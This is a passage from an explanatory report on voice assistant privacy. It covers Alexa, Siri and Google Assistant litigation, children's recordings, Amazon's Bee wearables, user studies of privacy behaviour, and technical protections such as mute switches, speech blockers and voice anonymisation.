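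Apple's $95 million settlement was larger but left out more bystanders. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the same federal court limited the settlement to people who owned or bought a Siri device and whose private communications Apple obtained when Siri was activated by accident. A wife with no Apple device gets nothing for what her husband's HomePod recorded. Payments have begun, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments*.

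| Case | Who is covered | A bystander with no device of her own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garner* (Amazon) | Three people who had not registered a device | Can sue, but only individually | Claims over false wakes can continue |
| Illinois voiceprints (Amazon) | People whose voiceprint Amazon created | Included if Amazon created a voiceprint of her | Class certified, with no decision on whether Amazon broke the law |
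| Google Assistant | Buyers, users and members of users' households | Included if she lived with a user | $68 million settlement |
| Siri (Apple) | Owners and buyers of Siri devices | Not included | $95 million settlement |

Neither settlement proves wrongdoing. Google denies the allegations, and according to the notice, the court did not decide who was right. Apple did not acknowledge any wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple might have to pay about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial. They settled for about 6% of that. They may have thought their chances were poor, or that years of further litigation were not worth the risk. Apple may simply have wanted to end the case.

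### Children's recordings

Regulators can succeed where individual customers fail because they do not have to find a parent who read the privacy policy and relied on it. In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled for $25 million. The resulting court order required it to delete inactive child profiles and prohibited it from improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

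The action relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended its rule under the act in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now lists voiceprints as personal information and prohibits companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

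A company can process a child's voice request without the prior parental consent it would otherwise need if it uses the audio only to answer the request and deletes it immediately afterwards. For example, it can play a song that an eight-year-old girl asks for. It needs a parent's consent to keep the recording to improve its speech recognition, or to create a voiceprint so that Alexa can identify her next time.

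The rule works best when the child has her own profile. It applies to services aimed at children, and to companies that actually know they are dealing with a child. When a visiting friend talks to an Echo registered to an adult, Amazon may not know that a second child is speaking. The friend's parents, who are entitled to consent for her, may not know that the house has an Echo. Once a child turns 13, the act no longer covers her, though she may have no more control over the family's speaker than before.

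A parent's consent also does little to protect a child from the parent. A father who agrees to have his daughter's requests collected can read them, including a question about her body that she was too embarrassed to ask him. Reading them may be sensible supervision when she is six but quite intrusive when she is twelve.

There is less research on what companies do with children's speech than the amount written about it would suggest. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025) screened 1,930 publications and included 171, although its breakdown of themes counts 187. It mainly examines whether smart devices can intentionally and secretly record private conversations, and concludes that they can and in some documented cases have done so.

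The examples Shouli and colleagues give are false wakes and contractors who reviewed recordings without users' explicit knowledge. Both are real intrusions, but a false wake is an accident, and neither example shows that a company secretly switched on a microphone to listen to children. The review includes opinion papers as well as studies of users, and Shouli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on actual cases of misuse. Their clearest example of harm to children is a security failure, the 2017 cyberattack on the connected-toy maker CloudPets, which exposed about two million voice recordings between children and their parents.

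The review better supports the claim that children cannot give informed consent. Terms of service are rarely written for young readers, and many adults also misunderstand what these devices do. A clearer explanation might help a teenager decide what to say near a speaker, but it would not let her refuse one that her parents want.

### What European guidance requires

In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on voice assistants that cover people who did not set up the device. Besides registered users, the guidelines identify unregistered users, who speak to the assistant on purpose, and accidental users, who are recorded without meaning to use it. Companies are supposed to inform all three groups.

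Under the guidelines, a company can process a request in order to answer it, but needs consent to use information from the device for other purposes, such as advertising. Recognising someone by a voiceprint requires explicit consent, and the company should offer another way to identify people who refuse. If the company discovers that the device recorded somebody after a false wake, it should check whether it has a legal basis for each use of the recording and otherwise delete it. Tesoriero's conversation about the debt would be a clear candidate for deletion. In *Garner*, Amazon's practice was to keep such recordings.

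Under EU law, children can consent to online services themselves from age 16, though countries can lower this to 13. Below that age, a company that relies on consent needs it from a parent.

The guidelines explain how regulators interpret the law, not how well companies follow it. A speaker without a screen probably cannot properly inform a guest who arrives halfway through dinner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also leaves a large gap for people at risk from someone they live with. It does not cover purely personal or household activities, so a woman could complain about how a company handles her recordings but would probably have to rely on other laws against a husband who goes through them.

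### Bee and conversations outside the home

Amazon now also sells devices that listen to conversations without waiting for a wake word. On 15 October 2026 it introduced two products from Bee, a company it acquired in 2025. Bee Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to clothing, and Bee Eclipse attaches to the back of a phone. While switched on, they turn conversations into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. This could greatly help someone with a poor memory after a hospital appointment. But recording other people is part of the products' purpose, whereas a smart speaker does it mainly by accident.

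Amazon (2026) describes several safeguards in Bee, a wearable device. The wearer turns the microphone on and off with a button, and a light shows when it is on. Bee processes audio as it comes in and then deletes it. The wearer can set the device to turn itself off after a period without sound, such as 5 or 15 minutes. Each time users start recording, the app prompts them to get permission from the other people on the call.

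Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, objected that the prompt and the light reach the wearer, not the people being recorded, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*. In response, Amazon pointed to the automatic shut-off and the reminders to ask permission.

Williams's objection is strongest against the prompt, because the prompt depends on the wearer to pass the question on, and someone who wants to record a partner secretly can ignore it. The automatic shut-off saves battery and may prevent some forgotten recordings, but it works only when nobody is making a sound, so it does not protect people who are talking. The light could warn others, but experience with Meta's smart glasses suggests that it may not do so reliably. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the BBC found videos explaining how to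 cover or disable the glasses' recording light, and none of the women it interviewed had noticed the light.

Deleting the audio is a more substantial protection because nobody can later play back the speaker's voice or make a voiceprint from it, but a transcript can remain. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reports that the wearer keeps the transcripts, and that Bee says neither it nor Amazon can read them unless the wearer shares them. If a friend mentions over lunch that she is pregnant, the company may be unable to read the transcript, but the wearer still has a searchable record of what she said.

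In *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*, Bishop (2026) reports that Bee subscribers who choose to connect the device to Amazon's shop will get shopping suggestions based on products people mention in everyday conversation. Only the wearer opts in, but the suggestions may draw on a friend's mention of prams. Klosowski (2026) argues in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* that such devices make strangers, colleagues and family part of one person's privacy choices.

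American federal law may not protect the friend much, because the wearer is a party to the conversation and can consent to recording it, but some states require everyone's consent. The wearer's legal position would be weaker if she left her phone on the café table with Bee Eclipse running and went to the toilet, because she would no longer be part of the conversation it was summarising.

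## What users know and do about their privacy

A Bee wearer can switch off the microphone, and the owner of a smart speaker can mute it with a button, but few owners do. Studies in the United States and Britain have found that many people dislike what companies do with their recordings but hardly ever use the controls those companies provide. Indifference could explain this, but other explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

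### Diaries and interviews in Michigan

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub studied 34 people around the University of Michigan in the summer of 2017. The 17 who had a smart speaker kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they decided not to, and when it woke by accident. The researchers then interviewed them at home. The other 17 had considered getting a speaker but decided against it, mainly for reasons other than price. The researchers did not mention privacy in the recruitment material, to avoid attracting mostly people who already cared about it.

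No users wrote in their diaries about trying to keep something from the speaker. Six reported accidental activations and found them funny. Most put the speaker wherever it would pick up their voices best, and nobody mentioned privacy as a reason for where they put it. Eleven knew that a button turned off the microphone, but only two had used it, one of them to stop his child playing with the speaker. Two others noticed the button during the interview and assumed that it silenced the speaker's voice.

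Fifteen of the 17 users knew about the history of their requests, but only one had deleted anything from it. Most looked at it for amusement. One checked what his house sitters had asked for while he was away, and another replayed children's questions as keepsakes.

Two of the users, whose spouses had set up the speaker, didn't know about the mute button. Two people are too few to generalise from, but the woman whose partner reads about her clinic is in the same position.

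Nine of the non-users thought a speaker would not be useful enough, and eight refused to have one because of privacy. Surveys of owners therefore leave out the people whose privacy concerns changed their behaviour the most.

### What owners knew about their recordings

People may answer differently when they hear a real recording than when asked about privacy in general. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) therefore built a browser extension that fetched each participant's history from Amazon or Google and played back five random recordings. The researchers never received the recordings. The 116 American owners who took part in February 2019 typically had about 1,850 stored interactions each.

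| What participants knew or had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Knew that the company kept recordings indefinitely | 48% |
| Knew that they could look at their past recordings | 44% |
| Knew that they could also delete them there | 24% |
| Had taken any step to protect their privacy from the speaker | 19% |
| Had ever deleted a recording | 8% |

Most participants (72%) said they had never had privacy concerns about the speaker. Yet they considered permanent storage unacceptable for 47% of the recordings they heard, and would have deleted 26%. Nearly two-thirds wanted companies to delete recordings after a fixed period, and the median period they chose was 28 days. Most of the participants' own requests seemed too dull to worry about, but some participants were more protective of other people than of themselves. One grandparent was upset to find a granddaughter's voice in the history.

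Participants also judged that more than one recording in ten was accidental or contained only noise or a television. This is about ten times the share of false wakes in the *Garner* order. The two figures are not fully comparable, because some noise may have followed a genuine wake word and the survey took place seven years before the order. But the extension had already removed recordings that the assistant identified as mistakes, so the true share in 2019 could have been higher.

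About 72% of the owners surveyed by Malkin and colleagues believed that nobody else in the household had access to their recordings, but many of them also said that someone else had the speaker's app or a link to the main account. The researchers estimate that up to 28% of participants may have been confused about who had access. All the participants controlled their device, and the researchers expected more concern among people who don't, but did not survey any.

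### Which listeners worry people

Participants in the same survey objected to quality checks on 15% of their recordings if a computer did the checking, and on 31% if an employee did. They answered before news broke that companies were using human reviewers. According to *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, people were surprised to learn that Amazon employees analysed Alexa audio. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans said it was unacceptable for smart speaker makers to share customers' recordings with police for criminal investigations, and 25% said it was acceptable.

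*Privacy and smart speakers* (2021) surveyed 367 British people in autumn 2019 and focused on the 336 who mainly used an Amazon or Google speaker. The survey measured concern about seven possible threats separately, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (very high): other members of the household, strangers such as hackers, the speaker itself as a kind of social presence, the company, its contractors, outside developers and the government. Concern about contractors and outside developers scored about 3, while concern about household members was lowest, at about 1.7.

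Respondents also rated how often they did 16 things to protect their privacy, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The average was 1.8 for measures such as muting or unplugging the speaker, 1.6 for managing stored data, and 1.4 for being careful about what they said. Almost three-quarters never turned the speaker off during a serious or private conversation.

The most common worries, about contractors and developers, had no clear link to any kind of protection after allowing for age, internet skills and other factors. People who worried about the company did more to protect themselves. So did people who worried about their household, who were more likely to manage their stored data and to watch what they said. The survey cannot show whether the worry or the action came first, since someone might start to worry only after reading their stored history and seeing how much it contains.

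Household members may score so low because most people trust those they live with. Even with an average of 1.7, a small minority could be afraid of their partners, and the answer matters most for them.

### Unplugging the speaker in Saudi homes

*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes much more protective behaviour among 16 users in Riyadh and Jeddah. Each participant received a kit to use at home for a week. It contained a diary, short scenarios, such as a speaker activating during a private conversation, and maps for marking where the speaker stood and where they felt their privacy was at risk. The researchers then interviewed everyone online in August and September 2024.

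Many participants muted or unplugged the speaker when they wanted privacy, and several avoided telling it anything sensitive. One participant (P15) unplugged it because "I didn't trust the mute button". About half checked the history or adjusted settings, while the rest did not know how or found the choices overwhelming.

Some participants in a study by Alorini and colleagues kept the speaker in a bedroom so that guests could not use it. This protects visitors, but it puts the microphone in a room that other participants considered too intimate for one. P1, a 19-year-old man, kept his Alexa device in his room because his family did not know he had it. He said he turned it off when someone came in, so his relatives' privacy depended on him remembering to do so. Another man, P8, recalled that a female visitor felt uncomfortable near a device with a camera. The researchers connect such reactions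 with Saudi norms about gender and family honour, but only three of their participants were women.

These norms may explain some of the contrast with Michigan. But the Saudi participants had kits that prompted them to think about privacy every day, whereas Lau and colleagues let participants raise the subject themselves before asking about it. Some of the Saudi answers also described what people would do in an imagined situation. The studies were small and seven years apart, so they cannot show that Saudis protect themselves more than Americans do.

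### Why concern so rarely changes behaviour

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The three main explanations for this gap lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why people do so little | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Convenience is worth more to them than the risk | People protect themselves more when a conversation is sensitive or protection is easy |
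| Misunderstanding | They do not know what the device stores or what controls exist | People act once they find out |
| Resignation | They think nothing they do will make a difference | Information alone changes little, but people may use an option they trust |

Much of what owners say is consistent with weighing privacy against the device's benefits. Eleven of the 17 Michigan users had accepted a loss of privacy for convenience or were willing to, and several said it was worth it. In Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues' *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (2019), people were more willing to share a conversation if they thought the service would be useful and did not find the conversation sensitive. British owners who valued their speaker for practical tasks were less likely to mute or unplug it.

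Users can weigh a device's risks against its benefits only if they have some idea of the risks. Someone who wrongly believes that Amazon deletes a recording after answering her question may make a choice that would be sensible only if she were right. It is also hard to tell from survey scores how people weigh risks and benefits. *From Framework to Practice* (2026), a survey of young people who use voice assistants, reports an average of 3.61 for perceived risk and 3.00 for perceived benefit. The higher risk score does not mean that they should be expected to stop using the assistant, because a point of risk is not necessarily equal to a point of benefit. Heavy users saw more benefit and less risk than light users, which could mean either that unworried people use assistants more or that using them makes people worry less.

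The best evidence of misunderstanding is that many owners in the American survey did not know about their stored recordings. Nearly a quarter said they would take steps to protect themselves because of what they had just learned, though nobody checked whether they did. Even among the 28 who already knew they could delete recordings, 19 had never done so, and those who explained why said they had nothing they needed to delete. People may also know that a setting exists but be unable to find it. Many of the young people in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) understood why privacy mattered but were not confident they could find the right setting or use it properly.

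Estimates of awareness also vary. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites research by Ammari and colleagues in which 27% of users did not know they could delete their history and 11% had deleted it. This suggests much wider awareness than in the survey by Malkin and colleagues, but a similarly low rate of deletion. If both are roughly right, telling people that they can delete their history would not by itself lead many of them to do it.

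Resignation could explain why. According to *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), the communication scholars Draper and Turow argued in 2019 that resignation is a rational response to companies that cultivate a feeling of helplessness. Two of the Michigan users had gone to great trouble to avoid intrusive services, then gave up because the alternatives took too much time. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) describes a similar change among 31 Chinese smartphone users over a decade. They began by accepting the permissions apps asked for, became wary when they noticed apps tracking them, and eventually felt unable to escape. The study describes their resignation as exhaustion rather than indifference.

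Other people avoid thinking about their privacy. One Michigan user was "afraid to dig too much into it" because she feared how much companies knew about her. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports that some users of AI companions deliberately ignore what companies do with their data so they can keep enjoying the relationship. This avoidance combines resignation with weighing privacy against enjoyment, and it may become more common with smart speakers as people have longer conversations with them.

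Resigned users would still be expected to act when they trust an option. When the Michigan researchers asked users how they would stop the speaker listening, nine thought of unplugging it before the mute button. One explained that she understood how electricity worked but not what the button did. The Saudi participants who unplugged their speakers had a similar reason. Indifference does not explain this well, because an indifferent person would not choose the less convenient way to turn off a microphone.

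In the British survey, people who worried more about the government were less likely to manage their stored data, perhaps because they thought the government would get the data anyway.

The explanations can also apply to the same person at different times. The woman in the kitchen may not know the account keeps a history. Once she finds out, she may decide the reminders are still worth having, or that her partner would learn about the clinic anyway.

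### What the 0.03% figure can tell us

It is hard to infer people's attitudes to privacy from how many of them use a setting. SecurityWeek and other news outlets report that less than 0.03% of customers used Amazon's now-withdrawn setting for processing audio on the Echo, but the figure comes from Amazon, and it is unclear which customers the company counted.

Only American owners of three Echo models, using them in English, could turn the setting on. If Amazon's 0.03% was a share of all Alexa customers and 1% of them were eligible, then 3% of eligible customers used the setting. If 10% were eligible, only 0.3% of them used it. Limited availability could make the setting look much less popular than it was. It probably does not explain all of the low use, though, because use among eligible customers would reach even a third only if fewer than one in a thousand Alexa customers were eligible.

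Even if few eligible customers used the setting, that would not prove they were indifferent to privacy. Most owners surveyed in 2019 did not know about a page that held all their recordings, and a setting on three models may have been even less well known. Customers who doubt that the mute button works have little reason to trust another control from the same company. Someone who unplugs her Echo before every private conversation would be among the 99.97% who did not use the setting. A cleaner working in the home who would have wanted the setting could not turn it on.

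Amazon said it was concentrating on the privacy tools customers used most. That is a reasonable use of engineers' time, but it favours controls people already know about. Owners may want a protection they have never used. In the American survey, 78% of respondents said they would probably turn on automatic deletion, which neither company offered at the time. People often overestimate what they will do, so this figure does not predict how many have turned it on since.

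### What protection costs people with less power

People who protect their privacy can lose more than convenience. Sannon and Forte reviewed 88 papers on privacy and marginalised groups and identified ten ways people respond to threats, each with its own drawbacks. The table applies their framework to smart speakers, using hypothetical examples.

| Response | Main costs | Example with a smart speaker |
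|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Continued exposure | A nanny assumes her employer can hear everything and takes no precautions |
| Not using the technology | Lost opportunities, exclusion | A disabled man goes without voice control of his lights |
| Withholding information | Being silenced | A teenager stops asking questions about her health |
| Controlling who sees what | Work, money, damaged relationships | A woman buys a second speaker and keeps it on her own account |
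| Giving false information | Mental effort, trouble if someone finds out | She records a clinic appointment as lunch with a friend |
| Using privacy technology | Suspicion, loss of evidence | Her partner asks why the history is empty |
| Physical workarounds | Less awareness of surroundings, coercion | He notices that she has unplugged the speaker |
| Asking for help | Bad advice, having to trust the helper | A neighbour fixes the settings and sees the history |
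| Agreeing on shared rules | Less independence, reliance on trust | Flatmates promise not to read each other's requests |
| Relying on someone else | Loss of control | A daughter deletes her father's recordings without asking him |

Papers in the review describe similar drawbacks to protecting privacy on other technologies. Women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh said that people associated private modes on phones with secret activities. In another study, almost half of the participants in Bangladesh said that locking data or apps might make their partners suspicious. Blind people who wore headphones to keep others from overhearing their screen readers could hear less of what was happening around them.

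Some people may leave their voice assistant history undeleted mainly for safety rather than convenience. A wife may know exactly how to delete her requests and care a great deal about her privacy, but decide that an empty history would be more dangerous than a full one. A survey would record only that she had never deleted anything.

Sannon and Forte call doing nothing "apathy", but they also quote a description of it as "a sense of futility masquerading as apathy". In one of the studies they reviewed, undocumented immigrants in the United States thought government surveillance was impossible to evade, so they did not try. Some owners of AI products express the same feeling. A participant in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) wrote, "At some point, I gave up." But giving up may have much worse consequences for an immigrant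 who could be deported.

### Who the studies leave out

Most of this research describes people in a few rich countries who chose their speaker and control it. Of the 85 papers with human participants that Seymour and colleagues reviewed, 47 drew all or most of their participants from the United States, 11 from Britain, 10 from Germany, two from India, two from Brazil and one from South Korea. China, Africa and the Middle East did not appear, so even a study of 16 Saudi users adds evidence from a region the earlier papers did not cover.

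The papers in the two reviews also used different methods. About two-thirds of the empirical papers on voice assistants and privacy were quantitative. Quantitative studies can show how common a worry is among owners, but they easily miss people whose reasons do not fit the questions. By contrast, 81% of the papers on marginalised groups, whose worries are more serious, were qualitative, but they usually concerned other technologies, most often social media.

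Coverage of marginalised groups is uneven too. Of the 88 papers, 28 were about disability, 14 about LGBTQ+ people and nine about abuse by partners. Only two focused mainly on race or ethnicity, and two on undocumented immigrants. This makes it hard to say whether a Black nanny and a white nanny would respond differently to the same speaker in an employer's kitchen, or whether one would face worse consequences for unplugging it.

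Some study methods exclude people who don't control the device's account. Malkin and colleagues' extension could play recordings only to someone who could log in to the account, so a woman whose partner controls it could not have taken part. Interviewing her at home would not necessarily solve the problem, since her partner might overhear or the speaker might record the conversation.

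## Technical and design protections and what they cost in function

Most technical protections limit what companies receive, and far fewer limit what people in the same home can learn about each other. A woman whose partner controls the Alexa account can still press the speaker's mute button, but she cannot shorten the time Amazon keeps her requests or end his access to them. Protecting her from one observer can also give another more data. For example, Alexa could use a voiceprint to hide her requests from her partner, but Amazon would then have her voiceprint.

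### The formal problem

Engineers want to release a version of a recording that lets the assistant do its job but reveals little about something sensitive. One way to write this is:

$$\max_{p(z\mid x)}\ \Pr\big(\hat{Y}(Z)=Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S;Z)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *X* is the original recording, and *Z* is the version that leaves the device. The rule *p(z|x)*, which may include some randomness, converts *X* into *Z*. *Y* is what the person asked for, and *Ŷ(Z)* is the assistant's best guess at it from *Z*. *S* is the sensitive trait, such as who is speaking, and *I(S;Z)* measures how much *Z* reveals about it. The designer wants the guess to be right as often as possible while keeping *I(S;Z)* no higher than *ε*.

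The measure *I(S;Z)*, called mutual information, is:

$$I(S;Z)=\sum_{s,z}p(s,z)\log_2\frac{p(s,z)}{p(s)\,p(z)}$$

It compares how often a trait *s* and a released version *z* occur together to how often they would by chance. If the two are unrelated, every fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so an observer learns nothing about the trait from *Z*.

Suppose the woman and her partner each make half the requests to turn on the kitchen light, and *S* is which of them spoke. The original recording identifies the speaker, so it reveals one bit about *S*. A disguised version that lets an observer guess the speaker correctly 75% of the time reveals about 0.19 bits, and one that lets the observer guess correctly 60% of the time reveals about 0.03. If the designer sets *ε* at 0.1, only the 60% version is acceptable, even if Alexa then gets more requests wrong.

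Whether a transcript identifies the person speaking depends partly on what the observer already knows. If two people share a smart speaker and both say "turn on the light", an observer can't tell from the transcript which of them spoke. But if one of them mentions a clinic appointment, the transcript identifies her to anyone who knows that only she has one.

The bound is an average, so a system can meet it and still expose someone who stands out. Suppose a version always revealed the identity of one of 100 equally likely speakers, such as a nanny with an unusual accent, but did nothing to tell the other 99 apart. It would reveal only 0.08 bits on average and pass a limit of 0.1, even though it gave her no protection.

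Nobody knows the true probabilities for real speech, so researchers usually test a system by attacking it.

### Mute switches

A mute switch stops the device from picking up any sound in the room. While it is on, the company receives no audio, the account holder can't listen through Drop In, and police will later find no recordings from that time.

This is only true if the switch works. A hardware switch cuts the electrical signal from the microphones, whereas a software switch makes the device ignore the signal, so a programming error or a hacker could defeat it. Olade, Champion and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* that it was often unclear which kind a smart speaker had. They suspected that many had software switches but reported no test of this.

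Muting a smart speaker turns off voice control for the whole household. Someone who has fallen cannot call for help through a muted speaker or unmute it by voice. The people who benefit most from voice control may therefore be least able to use muting, the device's simplest protection.

### On-device processing and Amazon's claim about the cloud

With on-device processing, the recording stays on the speaker, which either carries out the request itself or sends the company only a transcript. Amazon ended local audio processing on the Echo, saying that its new generative features relied on the cloud. But recognising speech takes far less computing than generating an answer.

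Speech recognition can run on cheap hardware. Olade and colleagues described a 2019 Google recogniser that was as accurate as the company's online system, used 80 MB of memory and ran faster than real time on one processor core. Larger recognisers tend to transcribe difficult speech more accurately. The largest Whisper model has about 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), which need about 3 GB of memory at two bytes each. An ordinary laptop has enough memory for this, but a HomePod mini 2 has only 2 GB.

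Language models usually need more memory. Developers often compress them to four bits per parameter, at which point a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB, one with 8 billion takes 4 GB, and one with 70 billion takes 35 GB, not counting working memory. People can download models of all these sizes and run them at home if they have the hardware. A small speaker would have trouble holding even the 3-billion-parameter model, while a laptop with 8 GB of memory could run the 8-billion one. Such models can interpret "make it cosier in here" as a request to dim the lamps, but they contain less knowledge than the largest models and make more mistakes on tasks with many steps.

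Amazon's claim is therefore convincing as a reason not to run its most capable models on an inexpensive speaker, but it does not explain why the audio has to leave the house. An Echo could transcribe the request itself and send only the text to a language model in the cloud, which is how Amazon's withdrawn setting worked with the older Alexa.

If the device sent only text, the language model would lose the speaker's tone, and a smaller recogniser might fail more often for people with dementia or a strong accent. Amazon also uses recordings to improve its services, so it would have a reason to want the audio even if the device had enough processing power to transcribe speech itself.

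### Filtering speech before it reaches the speaker

The Smart² Speaker Blocker is an open-source prototype that puts a second computer between the household and the smart speaker. The smart speaker's microphone sits in a soundproof enclosure with a small loudspeaker. The blocker records the room through its own microphone, splits speech into phrases at each pause, and transcribes them offline. It checks each phrase against the user's list of sensitive words and plays the permitted phrases to the smart speaker through the loudspeaker.

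A user can set the blocker to drop any phrase containing "password", or to block all sound for ten minutes after someone mentions a girlfriend. It can also delete a single word, replace the person's voice with a synthetic one, or block everything that does not begin with the wake word.

Olade and colleagues measured a processing delay of about 200 milliseconds. This excludes the time taken to replay the phrase, so a three-second request would reach the smart speaker more than three seconds late. The blocker's recogniser got 5.6% of words wrong in a quiet room and 7.5% with a recording of four people talking in the background, compared with 4.1% and 6.4% for Google's online service.

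The researchers also tried the blocker for two weeks in ten homes with 25 users. They reported that it filtered 91.8% of sensitive phrases, but of the 1,121 such phrases they detected, they recorded 959 as blocked and 92 as missed, which leaves 70 unexplained. If none of those 70 were blocked, the rate was 86%. They did not report how many harmless phrases the blocker stopped by mistake, so it is unclear how many requests users lost. To check the results, they sent the homes' unfiltered audio to Google for transcription, which shows how hard it is to test such a device without exposing the speech it is meant to protect.

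Nearly everyone (24 of the 25) turned on a mode that blocked loud speech. In interviews, several said that family arguments were among the most private things that happened at home. But this mode could also block shouts for help.

The researchers acknowledge that the blocker does not protect people from anyone who can physically reach it. Its settings could even expose users, because the prototype kept each user's sensitive words in a plain text file. If the woman listed the name of her clinic, her partner could find it there.

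### Deleting recordings automatically

Automatic deletion removes stored recordings after a set time, so it mainly limits what someone can find months later. The figures in *Garner* imply about 240 recordings a month. At that rate, an account would hold about 720 recordings with a three-month limit and 4,320 with an 18-month limit. The shorter limit doesn't protect someone whose partner reads the history every night, and it can destroy a survivor's evidence.

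### Disguising the voice

Speaker anonymisation reproduces the words of a recording in another voice. It aims to stop recipients from recognising the speaker while keeping the words clear enough for software to transcribe. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this while the person is still talking. The system extracts the content of the speech and regenerates it in someone else's voice, using a three-second sample of that voice.

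Researchers measure the damage to the words with the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{N_{\text{sub}}+N_{\text{del}}+N_{\text{ins}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

The word error rate is the number of words the recogniser replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the person actually said. If the recogniser transcribes "remind me about the clinic on Thursday" as "remind me about the clinic Tuesday", it has left out one word and replaced another, so the rate is two errors in seven words, or 29%. The formula counts the missing "on" as heavily as the wrong day, so *Beyond EER* (2026) also compares the meanings of the original and transcribed sentences.

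The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition, tests how well anonymised speech preserves the words and hides the speaker's identity. Its attackers have the anonymisation software, several other recordings of each target, and anonymised speech to train on. The table shows their equal error rate, where 50% would mean they did no better than guessing.

| System | Attacker | Equal error rate | Word error rate |
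|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 2026 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Small model by Schneider and colleagues | 2026 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Best of the organisers' English baselines | 2026 | 17.1% | 4.5% |
| LiveAnon | 2026 | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| LiveAnon | 2024 | 32.3% | 4.3% |
| Transcription followed by synthetic speech | 2024 | 49.5% | 3.8% |

The small model comes from *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the organisers' corrected results for the original speech and the baseline. Kim and colleagues measured 18.6% for the same baseline, so differences of a point or two may mean little. Making a voice hard to identify currently adds about two or three errors per hundred words in clear English, which many users would barely notice.

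### Why stronger attackers matter

The best result in the table comes from the 2024 challenge, described in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The system that achieved it transcribed each recording and had a synthetic voice read out the text, so almost nothing of the original voice remained. Only six of the 36 entries reached an equal error rate of 40%.

A later competition invited researchers to attack seven of the systems. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44%, which would lower a rate of 40% to between 22% and 30%. For 2026, the organisers trained their attacker on about 9,000 hours of speech that software had converted into other voices (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*). LiveAnon's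 rate fell from 32.3% to 18.0%, although the system had not changed.

Error rates also depend on the recordings. One recogniser tested in *Beyond EER* had an error rate of 4.8% on one set of undisguised recordings and 29.7% on the same set at a lower sampling rate. A high error rate can therefore mean that the attacker or the audio was poor. In *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), software that traces converted voices to the original speaker included the right person in its top five guesses 91.5% of the time, even after the researchers added heavy noise.

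Mathematical guarantees could make privacy depend less on what the latest attacker can do. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) provides one and reached an equal error rate of up to 41.2% in the 2024 test. But a guarantee covers only the information its definition includes, and people whose voices are disguised can still reveal who they are by saying their names.

### Anonymisation on a smart speaker

These systems are not ready for an ordinary smart speaker. LiveAnon delays speech by 340 to 500 milliseconds and ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The model by Schneider and colleagues is much smaller, with about 99 million parameters. Its output sounds robotic, but this matters little if only software has to recognise the words. The test may overstate how well the model preserves words, because the recogniser used for scoring was of the same type as the one used in training.

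The Challenge's tests of identification and word accuracy also use clean recordings of people reading aloud, none of them children or people with speech disorders. Word accuracy is much worse in some other languages. One of the organisers' multilingual baselines disguised French speakers almost perfectly, but the disguised speech had a word error rate of 22%, compared with 6% for the original recordings. In German the rate for disguised speech was 31%. With this kind of disguise, a voice assistant could therefore misunderstand a French-speaking nanny much more often than her English-speaking employer. Protection can also differ between men and women. One 2024 entry protected women better, with an equal error rate of 34%, compared with 20% for men.

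Whether losing a feature of speech is a drawback depends on who is choosing the protection. The Challenge rewards systems that preserve emotion, partly because call centres want to analyse it. Transcribing speech and then synthesising it from the text lost most of the emotion, which is a failure by that measure. But someone who fears emotional profiling would treat emotion as part of *S*, the information to hide.

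A more basic problem is that Amazon knows which account an Echo belongs to. Even if the woman's voice were disguised, she would still be one of two likely speakers, and Amazon might be able to tell which from her words. Anonymisation could give more protection when a company separates recordings from the account and gives them to reviewers or researchers.

### Indicators, profiles and guest modes

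None of these ways of processing audio stops the woman's partner from reading a history that contains her words. To prevent that, the device has to treat the people in a home as separate users who may not trust one another.

Indicators at least show people when a microphone is on. He and colleagues recommend a sound when a device starts analysing what it picks up, and a home display showing which sensors are active. Domestic workers and visitors should be able to understand these without an app, and employers should not be able to switch them off. Indicators do not reduce what the device collects, and frequent sounds could irritate people or confuse someone with dementia.

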